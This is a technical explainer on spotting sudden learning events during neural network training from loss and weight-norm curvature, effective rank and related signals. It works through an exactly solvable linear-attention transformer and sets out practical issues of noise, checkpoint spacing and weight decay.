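# Detecting critical steps in neural network training from loss curvature, weight-norm curvature and effective rank

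## What a learning event is and why one would look for it in the weights

A learning event is a short stretch of training in which a neural network's behaviour or internal structure changes markedly. For example, language models have learned to continue patterns from their prompt within such a stretch, and small networks have gone from memorising the answers to sums to working them out. Researchers have proposed several quantities as signs that a learning event is under way. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) derived four of these quantities from a model simple enough to solve exactly, and suggested using them to choose when to test a model's behaviour.

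### Training, weights and attention heads

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. At each training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. The loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps. It typically falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The training program occasionally saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Anyone who later wants to know what the model was like partway through training has to work from these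 checkpoints.

Most weights are stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The simplest summary of a matrix is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures the overall size of the weights but not their arrangement. The singular values measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes. A matrix with singular values 5 and 5 stretches both directions equally, while one with 7 and 1 stretches one direction seven times as much as the other. Both have the same norm, the square root of 50, so the norm alone does not distinguish them. Effective rank, roughly the number of directions a matrix uses, is 2 for the first matrix and about 1.5 for the second.

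Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and adds to it layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between tokens' vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head does two separable jobs. The product of its query and key weights, the QK matrix, determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The product of its output and value weights, the OV matrix, determines what information it passes on from them. Researchers can plot where a head attends and read the plot directly, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes, whereas the information it moves is a dense, unlabeled vector. Mainali and Teixeira compute effective rank and related signals on both products.

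### Two standard examples

In-context learning is doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured it more broadly, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In their transformers with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. During the same period, the models formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The loss curve also has a small bump during this period.

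In grokking, a network generalises to unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and held back the other half. The network got nearly all the training answers right in under 1,000 steps. On the held-back half, it showed very little sign of generalising before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy only near 1,000,000. Someone using training accuracy to decide when to stop would have ended the run before the network generalised.

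Neither example settles how sudden a change must be to count. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) offers a formula that works on any recorded score f. Choose a gap Δ, say 5,000 steps, and find the step t at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. This compares the change over the next 5,000 steps with the change over the last 5,000. For a rising score such as accuracy, it picks out the moment when the climb speeds up most. For a falling loss it picks out the foot of the drop, unless one flips the sign. The formula also returns a step for every curve, including a curve on which nothing happens, and the step depends on the choice of Δ. Deciding that an event took place therefore requires a threshold as well.

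### Why testing behaviour is not enough

The usual way to find out what a model can do is to give it questions or tasks and score the answers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports the cost of one such test. The researchers had a language model write 200 queries for each behaviour of interest and ran the test on a family of 25 models, 24 of which they had deliberately trained to have an odd behaviour. The evaluation took about 87.5 minutes and cost $92.50, or $3.70 a model. This is cheap for one behaviour at one checkpoint, but testing fifty behaviours at a thousand checkpoints would cost about $185,000 at the same rate. Tests that require a long task cost more than those that need a single answer.

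Studies of training often use few checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 for their large models. Fifteen evenly spaced checkpoints are almost 7 percent of a run apart. In a large model, the rise of in-context learning is over after perhaps 2 percent of training, so it would end before the first checkpoint.

More money would buy more checkpoints, but somebody would still have to think of an ability before anyone could test for it. The queries in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* targeted behaviours the researchers already knew about. Nobody has a list of such behaviours for an ordinary model, and Elhage and colleagues observe that developers and users routinely discover capabilities, some of them harmful, years after training. Research on sudden changes has mostly had the same limitation. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language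 Model Training* that earlier researchers chose a skill in advance and then looked for a jump in it.

The loss curve requires no list of skills, but it averages over a great many predictions. If a model picks up one skill at step 10,000 and another at step 11,000, and each affects a small share of the data, the separate drops add up to a smooth slope. Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that this averaging hides most learning events. The bump that accompanies in-context learning is an exception because the change affects so much of the text. Olsson and colleagues write that the arrival of arithmetic, by contrast, would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

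A lasting change in what a network computes must show up in its weights in some form, because nothing else in the network changes during training. But the weights can change without affecting what the network computes. For example, doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights changes the norm of both matrices but leaves the head's behaviour exactly as it was, which is one reason to compute signals on the QK product instead of on its factors. A signal from the weights gives a time and little else, so someone still has to work out which ability to test. Mainali and Teixeira suggest in their closing discussion that their measures could be used to time behavioural tests; their experiments compare the measures with events that were already known.

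### Two meanings of "loss curvature"

Researchers use "loss curvature" for two different quantities, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

The curvature Mainali and Teixeira measure is time curvature, the bend of a curve over training time. The second derivative of the loss with respect to time is zero when the loss falls at a steady rate and large where a plateau gives way to a sudden drop. Strictly, they compute curvature from the autocorrelation of the loss, a measure of how well the loss curve matches a copy of itself shifted in time, and they apply the same idea to the norm of the weights. Olsson and colleagues also mean curvature over time when they remark that the bump is the only place where the loss is not convex.

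The other meaning of curvature concerns a single training step. The loss can be treated as the height of a landscape in which each weight is a coordinate. Landscape curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights change. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes it completely. Hessian sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers can find the largest eigenvalue without writing the matrix out, but in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note that this can take hundreds of iterations and that most studies have stayed near 10 million weights. They instead use critical sharpness,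 which is 2 divided by the smallest step along the current update direction that makes the loss rise. Measuring it usually takes five or six forward passes, which run data through the model without calculating slopes.

Two other measures are related to landscape curvature. The commutator defect compares where the weights end up after a training step on batch A and then one on batch B with where they end up if the order is reversed. Both orders lead from the same starting weights to the same point if the slope is the same everywhere nearby, but generally not if the landscape curves. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses this measure to anticipate grokking. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how many ways the weights can move with little change in the loss, with a lower value meaning more ways. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development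 in Transformers* (2024) tracks the LLC through training alongside changes in structure and behaviour.

The two meanings do have a mathematical connection, which makes them easier to mix up. Suppose the weights slide continuously downhill along the gradient g, the vector of slopes. The loss L then falls at a rate equal to the squared length of g. Differentiating once more gives

d²L/dt² = 2 gᵀHg,

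where H is the Hessian. So the loss curve bends according to the landscape's curvature along the gradient, multiplied by twice the gradient's squared length. A landscape can be extremely sharp in some other direction without bending the loss curve at all. Real training follows the formula only loosely, because batches are noisy, the learning rate changes and common optimisers rescale the step for each weight. Landscape curvature has a complication of its own here: Kalra and colleagues report that sharpness closely follows the learning-rate schedule, so a rise in it may reflect a setting that an engineer changed and nothing that the model learned.

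### Coinciding, preceding and causing

When a signal peaks around the time a model gains an ability, the weakest claim one can make is that the two coincide. Olsson and colleagues found this coincidence between induction heads and in-context learning in dozens of models. They cautioned that both changes might come from a third, such as the model learning to combine its layers, and that a coincidence is weak evidence with only 15 points in time. A signal that only coincides with events can still help someone choose among saved checkpoints after a run.

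A warning signal must precede the event, but a signal can do so without reliably predicting it. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. In the runs that generalised, the commutator defect began to climb 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation at the standard learning rate. The defect also climbed, by a factor of 30 to 50, on two operations where the networks never generalised. The start of the climb was therefore not enough to tell which runs would generalise. A useful account of lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the change in behaviour, has to include the false alarms.

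Showing that a signal reflects a cause requires an intervention. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that even one-layer models could form induction heads, those models also developed in-context learning. Removing induction heads from small models took away much of this ability. They had no removal experiments for their large models and describe that evidence as correlational. Xu suppressed the part of each update that lay outside the main path of the weights, which prevented generalisation, while boosting the defect had no effect. Xu concludes that movements outside this path are necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The role of the defect itself remains in some doubt, because discarding part of every update could hinder learning for other reasons.

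A signal can help us decide when to test a model even if it doesn't cause the model to change, just as sailors can use a falling barometer to predict storms it doesn't cause. The signal's usefulness depends on how early it appears and how often it is a false alarm.

### Which signals work during training

An alarm also has to be available while training is still running. Subspace distance compares the directions of a weight matrix at one step with those of the final matrix, which does not exist yet in a live run. Comparing against the latest checkpoint instead would show only whether the directions have changed recently. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method for finding hidden events has a similar limit, since it selects its directions using checkpoints from the whole run.

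Time curvature can be computed during training, but only after a delay. The formula in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* uses the value at t + Δ, so with a gap of 5,000 steps, a given step can't be assessed until 5,000 steps later, and smoothing a noisy curve can add to the delay. Effective rank can be computed from the current matrix alone. Its marginalised form also requires an assumption about which component the model learned first, which is easier to make after seeing the whole run.

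| Signal | What it tracks | What it needs | Live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time curvature of the loss | Bends in the loss curve | Recorded losses before and after the step | Yes, with a delay |
| Time curvature of a weight norm | Bends in the growth of the weights | Recorded norms before and after the step | Yes, with a delay |
| Effective rank | Roughly how many directions a matrix uses | The current matrix | Yes |
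| Marginalised effective rank | The same, without the components learned first | The current matrix and an assumed order of learning | Yes, if the assumed order is right |
| Subspace distance | How far a matrix's directions are from their final ones | The current matrix and the final one | No |
| Hessian sharpness | Landscape curvature in the sharpest direction | Weights, data and many second-derivative calculations | In small models; usually too costly in large ones |
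| Critical sharpness | Landscape curvature along the current update | Weights, data, the update direction and 5–6 forward passes | Yes |
| Commutator defect | How much the order of two training steps matters | Weights, two batches and four forward-backward passes per measurement | Yes |
| Local learning coefficient | How many ways the weights can move with little change in the loss | Weights at one checkpoint and an estimate of how the loss behaves nearby | Yes, at saved checkpoints |

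## Why learning comes in stages: a small transformer that can be solved exactly

Mainali and Teixeira's transformer is small enough that equations give its weights at every moment of training. It has one layer and one attention head, and it learns a simple form of in-context learning. Its loss curve still has plateaus and sudden drops, and the equations show what causes them.

### The task and the model

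Each prompt contains N input-output pairs that follow a linear rule, and then a new input, the query. The network has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to the query. Researchers call this task in-context linear regression.

With single numbers in place of vectors, the calculation fits on one line. Suppose the rule is "multiply by 3", the examples are 1 → 3 and −2 → −6, and the query is 4. The head multiplies the query by each example's input, multiplies the result by that example's output, and takes the average:

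[(4 × 1) × 3 + (4 × −2) × −6] / 2 = 30.

The right answer is 12, so the head has to scale its result by 0.4. If the rule were "multiply by 5", the head's result would be 50 for the same inputs and the right answer would be 20, so the factor would still be 0.4. The factor depends only on the inputs because it is 1 divided by their average square, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Fixed weights can therefore handle rules that never came up in training, as long as the inputs keep roughly the same spread.

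In the model, this factor is the product of two trainable weights, p and q. The weight q is in the QK matrix and scales the comparison between inputs, while p is in the output matrix and scales the head's output. Training has to raise the product pq from nearly zero to the right value. Mainali and Teixeira call the attention linear because it omits softmax, the function a standard head uses to turn the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to one.

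In the full model, inputs and outputs are vectors with d entries, each rule is a d × d matrix W, and p and q are d × d matrices too. The researchers draw P rules before training and keep reusing them with fresh examples. Two further blocks of weights could affect the answer, but if they start at zero their average gradient is also zero, so the analysis leaves them there. For long prompts, the prediction is then approximately

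ŷ = p W Σ̂ q x,

where x is the query and Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the example inputs, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The answer is right when p and q cancel out Σ̂ and leave Wx.

### One equation for each direction

Inputs usually spread further in some directions than in others. One can always find d perpendicular directions along which they vary without correlation. Each of these directions is a mode, and s is the variance of the inputs along it. Mainali and Teixeira choose rules that stretch or shrink inputs along these same directions. If p and q also start out aligned with them, they stay aligned, and the matrix problem splits into d separate problems with two numbers each. For a single mode,

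τ dp/dt = q(1 − pq/a∞)

τ dq/dt = p(1 − pq/a∞)

with τ = 1/(ηP s²). Here η is the learning rate and t counts passes through all P rules; in the rest of this section, a step means one such pass. The final value of pq is a∞ = N/((N + 1)s + T), where T is the total variance over all modes. For very long contexts this becomes 1/s, as in the example with single numbers.

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so growth is very slow while both are small. If both are exactly zero, neither changes. This is a saddle point, where the loss curves upward if p and q move away from zero with opposite signs and downward if they do so with the same sign. Training lingers near the saddle point before moving away. With long contexts, the downward curvature along the line p = q is s², so modes with larger variance leave sooner.

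The two equations also keep p² − q² constant throughout training, because scaling p up and q down by the same factor doesn't change the loss. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal. In that case the product a = pq follows the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it reaches a limit:

τ da/dt = 2a(1 − a/a∞).

Its solution, from a starting value a₀, is an S-shaped curve:

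a(t) = a∞ / [1 + (a∞/a₀ − 1) e^(−2t/τ)].

The loss adds up the contributions of all the modes:

L(t) = ½ Σ s[(s/a∞)a² − 2sa + 1].

For very long contexts, this simplifies to ½ Σ s(1 − a/a∞)². Each mode's contribution falls from s/2 to zero during training. If the waiting times are far enough apart, the loss drops once for each mode and stays nearly level between drops.

### A worked example

In this example, three modes have input variances 2, 1 and 0.5, the contexts are very long, ηP = 0.01, and every a starts at 0.001.

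| Input variance s | τ | Final value of a | Half-way step | Steps from 10% to 90% | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.5 | 78 | 50 to 105 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 345 | 235 to 455 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 2 | 1,520 | 1,081 to 1,960 | 0.25 |

The loss starts near 1.75 and falls to 0.73 by step 150. It then falls again, to about 0.25 by step 500. At step 800 it is still 0.24, so someone watching only the loss might think training had finished, even though the third mode is less than 3 percent learned.

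The learning time Mainali and Teixeira give, (τ/2) ln(a∞/a₀), is when a mode reaches about half its final value, although they describe it as the time the mode takes to get near that value. At that time e^(−2t/τ) equals a₀/a∞, so the denominator of the solution is almost exactly 2. Reaching 99 percent of the final value takes another 2.3τ. The third mode gets there at about step 2,440, about 900 steps later than the formula gives.

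Halving the variance makes τ four times as long, but the timing also depends on the starting value of a. If every a started at 0.0001, the third mode would reach its half-way point 460 steps later and the first 29 steps later. Shorter contexts barely change the timing but leave some loss that training cannot remove. With 30 examples per prompt, the half-way points are steps 77, 338 and 1,473, and the final loss is about 0.20.

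The stages are distinct here because each variance is twice the next. With variances of 1 and 0.9, the two drops would merge into one, because the halfway points would be only 88 steps apart while each mode would need at least 220 steps to go from 10 to 90 percent.

### What the solution predicts for each signal

Each drop in the loss bends the curve twice, downward as a mode starts to grow quickly and upward as it levels off. The time curvature of the loss should therefore peak around each learning event, but the peaks differ greatly in size. With long contexts, the sharpness of a mode's bend is proportional to s/τ², and therefore to s⁵. In the example, the first mode bends the loss curve about 1,000 times as sharply as the third, although it removes only four times as much loss. A detection threshold based on the first event's peak would miss the other two events.

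The weight norm is less lopsided than the loss. When p and q start equal, the squared norm of p is the sum of the a's, which rises by 0.5, then 1, then 2. The largest rise comes with the smallest drop in loss, because directions with less variance require larger weights. The bends in the squared norm are proportional to s³, so the first is 64 times as sharp as the third.

Effective rank should fall and then recover. All the modes start with the same a, so the matrix of products begins with an effective rank of 3. The effective rank drops to about 1.1 near step 95, when the first mode is much larger than the others, then rises to about 2 by step 600 and ends at 2.6. Marginalised effective rank should show the same fall and recovery in the later modes.

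The solution assumes that the weights point in the right directions from the first step, so only their sizes change and it predicts nothing of interest about subspace distance. Mainali and Teixeira argue that the equations allow directions to settle before sizes do, and they look for this in non-linear networks. Subspace distance therefore has the weakest support from the theory of all the measures.

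### The method's origin in linear networks

The mathematics predates transformers. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training of a network with two weight matrices in a row and no non-linear function between them. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training is non-linear because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other.

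They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes of strength s. The strength of each mode in the network, u, follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), which is again a logistic equation, and the difference between the squares of the two weights again stays constant. The learning time is proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong correlations first. In Mainali and Teixeira's model it is proportional to 1/s², apart from the logarithm, because the input variance enters the gradient through both the examples and the query.

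Saxe and colleagues derived the formula for specially arranged starting weights, then tested it without that arrangement. Their data had 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, though competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A network with a non-linear function, tanh, behaved similarly, but they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

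### The assumptions

Mainali and Teixeira's simulations closely match their formulas for both the weights and the loss. But the simulations use the same linear network and the same kind of task as the formulas, so the match confirms the derivation and provides little evidence about ordinary transformers.

The alignment of rules and inputs is probably the least realistic assumption. We have no reason to expect real tasks to stretch inputs along exactly the directions in which the inputs vary. When they don't, progress in one mode changes the gradient in others, and the equations no longer separate. The solution also needs a learning rate small enough to treat training as a smooth curve, and it averages over the random choice of rules and examples. It therefore leaves out the noise and oscillation present in the loss curve of a real run. Squared error is another simplification, since language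 models train on the probability of the next token.

Starting with p equal to q matters less. Near the saddle, the sum p + q grows and the difference p − q shrinks, so small unequal weights usually drift towards equality. But the starting weights must be small. If every a in the three-mode example started at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the first mode would already be 20 percent learned, and the half-way points would move to steps 17, 110 and 589. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) raises this objection to similar theories that explain transformer plateaus by assuming diagonal attention and starting weights close to zero. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proving that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout as an open problem.

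A larger network can also go through stages that these two matrices would not show. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model in which other weights develop structure first, while the query and key weights stay close to their small initial values. The norm of the QK matrix would barely change during that first stage.

### How the arrangement of weights changes the stages

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, solved a closely related model and found that the same task can produce one drop in the loss or several. Each rule in their task maps a vector to a single number, and the network has several linear attention heads. They studied one version that merges each head's query and key weights into a single matrix, as in Mainali and Teixeira's model, and another that keeps them separate, as in real transformers.

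With merged weights and four-dimensional inputs, the loss stayed on one plateau and then dropped once. With separate weights, and heads that could each handle just one direction, it dropped four times. At each drop, one head's key and query weights grew and lined up with the direction of the next largest variance, and the loss fell by roughly that variance. The waiting time was again proportional to 1/s². The merged version's loss landscape has two kinds of resting point, where the network has learned either nothing or everything. The separate version's has 16, one for every possible set of learned directions, and training from small weights passes through five of them.

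Mainali and Teixeira also merge queries and keys, yet their model learns in stages because its output is structured differently. In Zhang and colleagues' merged model, each head has a single value weight, which multiplies its result for every direction. Once that weight has grown, all the directions can learn without another long wait. Mainali and Teixeira's model outputs vectors, and its output matrix has a separate entry for each mode, so each mode has to grow away from zero separately.

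Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, remove the multiplication by fixing the value weights and training only the merged query-key matrix, which makes the equations linear. Each mode then approaches its final value exponentially, with no wait at the start. Fixing p at 1 in the three-mode example has the same effect. Starting from q near zero, the modes reach half-way at about steps 9, 69 and 555. The order of learning stays the same, but the loss falls from the first step, and its time curvature declines steadily with no peak at any mode. Multiplying small weights together therefore causes the plateaus but not the order, which comes from the data.

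| Model | What has to grow from near zero | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Mainali and Teixeira | A pair of weights for each direction | One drop per direction, if variances differ enough |
| Zhang and colleagues, merged | Value weights shared by all directions, with the query-key weights | One drop |
| Zhang and colleagues, separate, one direction per head | A value, key and query for each direction | One drop per direction |
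| Bai and Huang | Only the query-key matrix, with no small weight multiplying it | Falls at once, with no initial plateau |

Heads in real transformers can each handle many directions. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of directions per head in runs with eight input directions. With one direction per head, there were eight plateaus; with two, only four plateaus were conspicuous, and with four, only two. The wait occurs when a new head's value weight has to grow, and the head's other directions then follow with a brief pause or none. You could count the drops in such a run to find how many heads had switched on, but the count would be lower than the number of directions learned. Standard heads also have an output matrix instead of a single value weight, so we can't infer from either model how many stages to expect from them.

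In Zhang and colleagues' runs with softmax attention, the loss still dropped abruptly, once with merged weights and several times with separate weights. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus until they disappeared and the loss decayed exponentially. The researchers note that practical starting weights often fall between these small and large values.

The data can also remove the stages. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, studied prompts whose input directions rotate at random from one prompt to the next. On average, no direction has a larger variance than the others, so the network cannot learn them one at a time. A single growing number describes its progress, even when the query, key and value weights train separately. When the directions stay fixed and their variances follow a power law, they find that a merged matrix trained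 from zero still learns the modes at different rates. However, the modes' contributions add up to a smooth power law in training time, without separate drops that a curvature measure could detect.

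## Measuring how sharply the loss and weight-norm curves bend over training time

A drop in the loss bends its curve downward and then upward, while a weight norm bends the opposite way as it rises from one level to the next. Mainali and Teixeira propose two signals based on these bends: the second derivative of the loss autocorrelation and the second derivative of the Frobenius norm of the active weight matrices, which are p and q in their solved model. They show both signals only on that model, where the peaks line up with the learning of each mode. For non-linear transformers they use effective rank and subspace distance instead, so they provide no evidence about time curvature in an ordinary transformer.

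### What "loss autocorrelation" could mean

Mainali and Teixeira's main text doesn't give a formula for the autocorrelation or state a window, lag or amount of smoothing, so at least two calculations fit the description.

The textbook autocorrelation of a loss curve with mean L̄ is

r(k) = Σ (L_t − L̄)(L_{t+k} − L̄) / Σ (L_t − L̄)².

This is a function of the lag k, not the training step, so its second derivative has peaks at lags. In the three-mode example from the solved model, these lags happen to be close to the right steps. The loss is much higher at the start than at the end, so comparing the curve with a shifted copy mostly compares the start with step k. If the mean is not subtracted, the peaks are near lags 70, 330 and 1,500, and the modes reach halfway at steps 78, 345 and 1,520. Subtracting the mean over a run of 2,500 steps adds false peaks. The largest is near lag 2,430, although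 nothing happens at that step in training. This peak is a mirror image of the first drop, counted back from the end of the run, and is higher than the real peaks for the second and third modes.

The other calculation compares each value with the one just before it within a moving window. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) describes this as a classical warning sign, because a system near a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances, which makes successive values more alike and increases their variance. The sign can fail when noise or a fast outside change causes the shift, because recovery need not slow down first. In a loss curve, the downward trend alone also makes neighbouring values alike, so one would have to remove the trend before looking for slower recovery.

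The procedure below differentiates a smoothed loss curve directly, which avoids the ambiguity and gives a training step. Because it is a substitute for Mainali and Teixeira's signal, it may not reproduce their plot.

### A repeatable procedure

1. Record the loss at every step and the norm of each weight matrix at a fixed interval, along with the learning rate and any other setting that changes.
2. Choose a time axis and space the points evenly along it.
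3. Fit a parabola by least squares to the points in a window around each step. This smooths the curve.
4. Take twice the coefficient of the parabola's squared term as the second derivative. With only three points a distance h apart, this is [f(t + h) − 2f(t) + f(t − h)]/h². The numerator is the formula from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*.
5. Measure the noise on a stretch where the curve is nearly straight, and keep only peaks well above it. Pair each downward bend in the loss with the upward bend that follows. In the three-mode example, the third drop bends the curve most sharply near steps 1,150 and 1,610.
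6. Repeat with half and double the window, and on another run if there is one.

### How differentiating twice magnifies noise

If the true loss at three successive recordings is 2.00, 1.99 and 1.96, the second difference is 2.00 − 2 × 1.99 + 1.96 = −0.02, a downward bend. If the recordings are off by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, they read 2.01, 1.98 and 1.97. The second difference becomes +0.02, so errors of about half a percent have turned a downward bend into an equally large upward one.

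Independent errors with standard deviation σ give the second difference an error with standard deviation √6 σ, or about 2.4σ. The curvature estimate divides this difference by h², where h is the spacing between points, so closer points give a noisier estimate.

### Checkpoint spacing

Wider spacing reduces noise but can miss an event. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes 45 new versions of the Pythia language models. The original and new models both have checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens. If in-context learning rises between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' models, the rise lasts from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, and only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside it. A second difference might still show a bend there, but it couldn't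 locate it to within a few hundred steps.

Calculating a norm takes one pass through the weights and no data, so a training program can log norms far more often than it saves checkpoints. For existing checkpoints, the uneven spacing needs care. Applied to steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, the equal-spacing formula finds a bend in a norm that grows at a perfectly steady rate. With gaps h₁ and h₂, the correct version is

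2[(f₃ − f₂)/h₂ − (f₂ − f₁)/h₁]/(h₁ + h₂).

### Smoothing width

The right amount of smoothing depends on how long the event lasts. Suppose each recorded loss in the three-mode example has random noise of 0.01. The third mode's sharpest bend is about 10⁻⁶ per step squared. For losses 100 steps apart, that gives a second difference of about 0.01, well below its noise of 0.024. Averaging the losses in each block of 100 steps before taking the second difference reduces that noise to 0.0024 and makes the bend visible.

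The same averaging would hide the timing of the first mode, which goes from 10 to 90 percent of its final value in 55 steps. For this mode, a gap of ten steps and no averaging would give a second difference of about 0.1, four times the noise. No single width works for both modes. Doubling both the block length and the gap cuts the noise in the curvature by a factor of about 5.7 but blurs any event shorter than a block.

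Measuring the loss on a fixed set of held-out text also helps, because much of the step-to-step variation in training loss comes from some batches being harder than others.

### Linear or logarithmic time

On a linear time axis, a late event can look flat only because it is slow. The table compares the growth of the three modes, each as a share of its final value. The bend columns show each bend as a multiple of the first mode's sharpest bend. The last column shows each mode's steepest slope on a logarithmic time axis, in units of its final value per e-fold increase in time.

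| Input variance | Half-way step | Sharpest bend, linear time | Sharpest bend, logarithmic time | Steepest slope, logarithmic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 345 | 1/16 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1,520 | 1/256 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

In linear time, the third mode's peak curvature is 1/256 of the first's, because curvature scales with 1/τ² and the third mode's τ is 16 times as long. In logarithmic time, the transitions are about equally steep, because a mode's waiting time and the length of its transition both grow with τ, so each transition takes up a similar fraction of the time elapsed.

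The size of the signal also depends on which curve one differentiates. In the solved model, the ratio is 64 instead of 256 for the squared norm. For the plain norm, which Mainali and Teixeira use, the first bend is about 150 to 200 times as sharp as the third, because the norm is already large by the time the third mode grows, and taking the square root shrinks the effect of further growth.

Logarithmic time has drawbacks of its own. Writing u for the logarithm of t,

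d²f/du² = t² d²f/dt² + t df/dt.

Because of the last term, a curve with a steady slope in linear time bends in logarithmic time. Logarithmic time also makes short events late in a run hard to see. A change that takes 1,000 steps around step 100,000 covers 1 percent of the elapsed time, so averaging over a 10 percent window would nearly erase it. For these reasons, it helps to calculate the curvature on both axes and report which one a peak came from.

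A model can also change suddenly on a linear time scale while its loss curve looks smooth. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Counts of correct and incorrect words, along with other vocabulary statistics, showed an abrupt shift from fragments to coherent words, but the training and validation losses showed no visible transition.

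### Whole-model or per-layer norm

A whole-model norm can hide a change in one layer. If a matrix with norm 1 doubles its norm inside a model with total norm 100, the total rises by only 0.015. In the solved model, the researchers know that learning happens in p and q, so they can leave out everything else. Nobody knows this in advance for a large network, so it is safer to record a norm for each matrix and, for attention heads, for the QK and OV products. This yields hundreds of curves, and some will have large peaks by chance.

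### Why a norm can bend when behaviour does not change

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer leaves its output unchanged. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) write this in *Weight-norm Criticality* as L(αu, v) = L(u, v), where L is the loss, u is the weights whose scale has no effect, v is the other weights and α is any positive number. The norm of u can therefore change without affecting the network's predictions.

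Weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step, makes this happen routinely. For a layer followed by normalisation, Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, gives the norm after one step of plain gradient descent as

‖w_{t+1}‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w_t‖² + η²‖g_t‖²,

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay and g the gradient. There is no cross term because the gradient is at right angles to the weights: moving along the weights' own direction only rescales them, which doesn't affect the loss. Decay pulls the norm down, each update pushes it up, and the two eventually balance.

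If the optimiser keeps its updates at roughly a constant size before multiplying by the learning rate, the weight norm's balance point is proportional to √(η/λ). *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) derives this relation and shows that the actual norm lags behind the balance point. For example, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the squared norm approaches its balance point over about 5,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its value then halves the norm's balance point. The norm, which had been level, starts falling immediately and takes about 20,000 steps to get most of the way to the new balance point. Its curvature peaks sharply at the cut, even if the network learned nothing then.

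One could subtract this predicted path from the recorded norm and look for bends in the remainder, but the prediction is rough. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) derives the exponential approach to balance and notes that its general formula does not accurately predict norms in practice. Gradient sizes often change rapidly early in training, and updates may not be at right angles to the weights.

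Even so, the effect is large enough to matter in language models. Defazio trained a model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens while gradually lowering the learning rate. With the standard optimiser, AdamW, the weight norm fell rapidly. When Defazio reduced the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, the norm was far more stable. The loss was also lower, so the two runs differed in more than their weight norms, but much of the norm's fall evidently came from the training settings.

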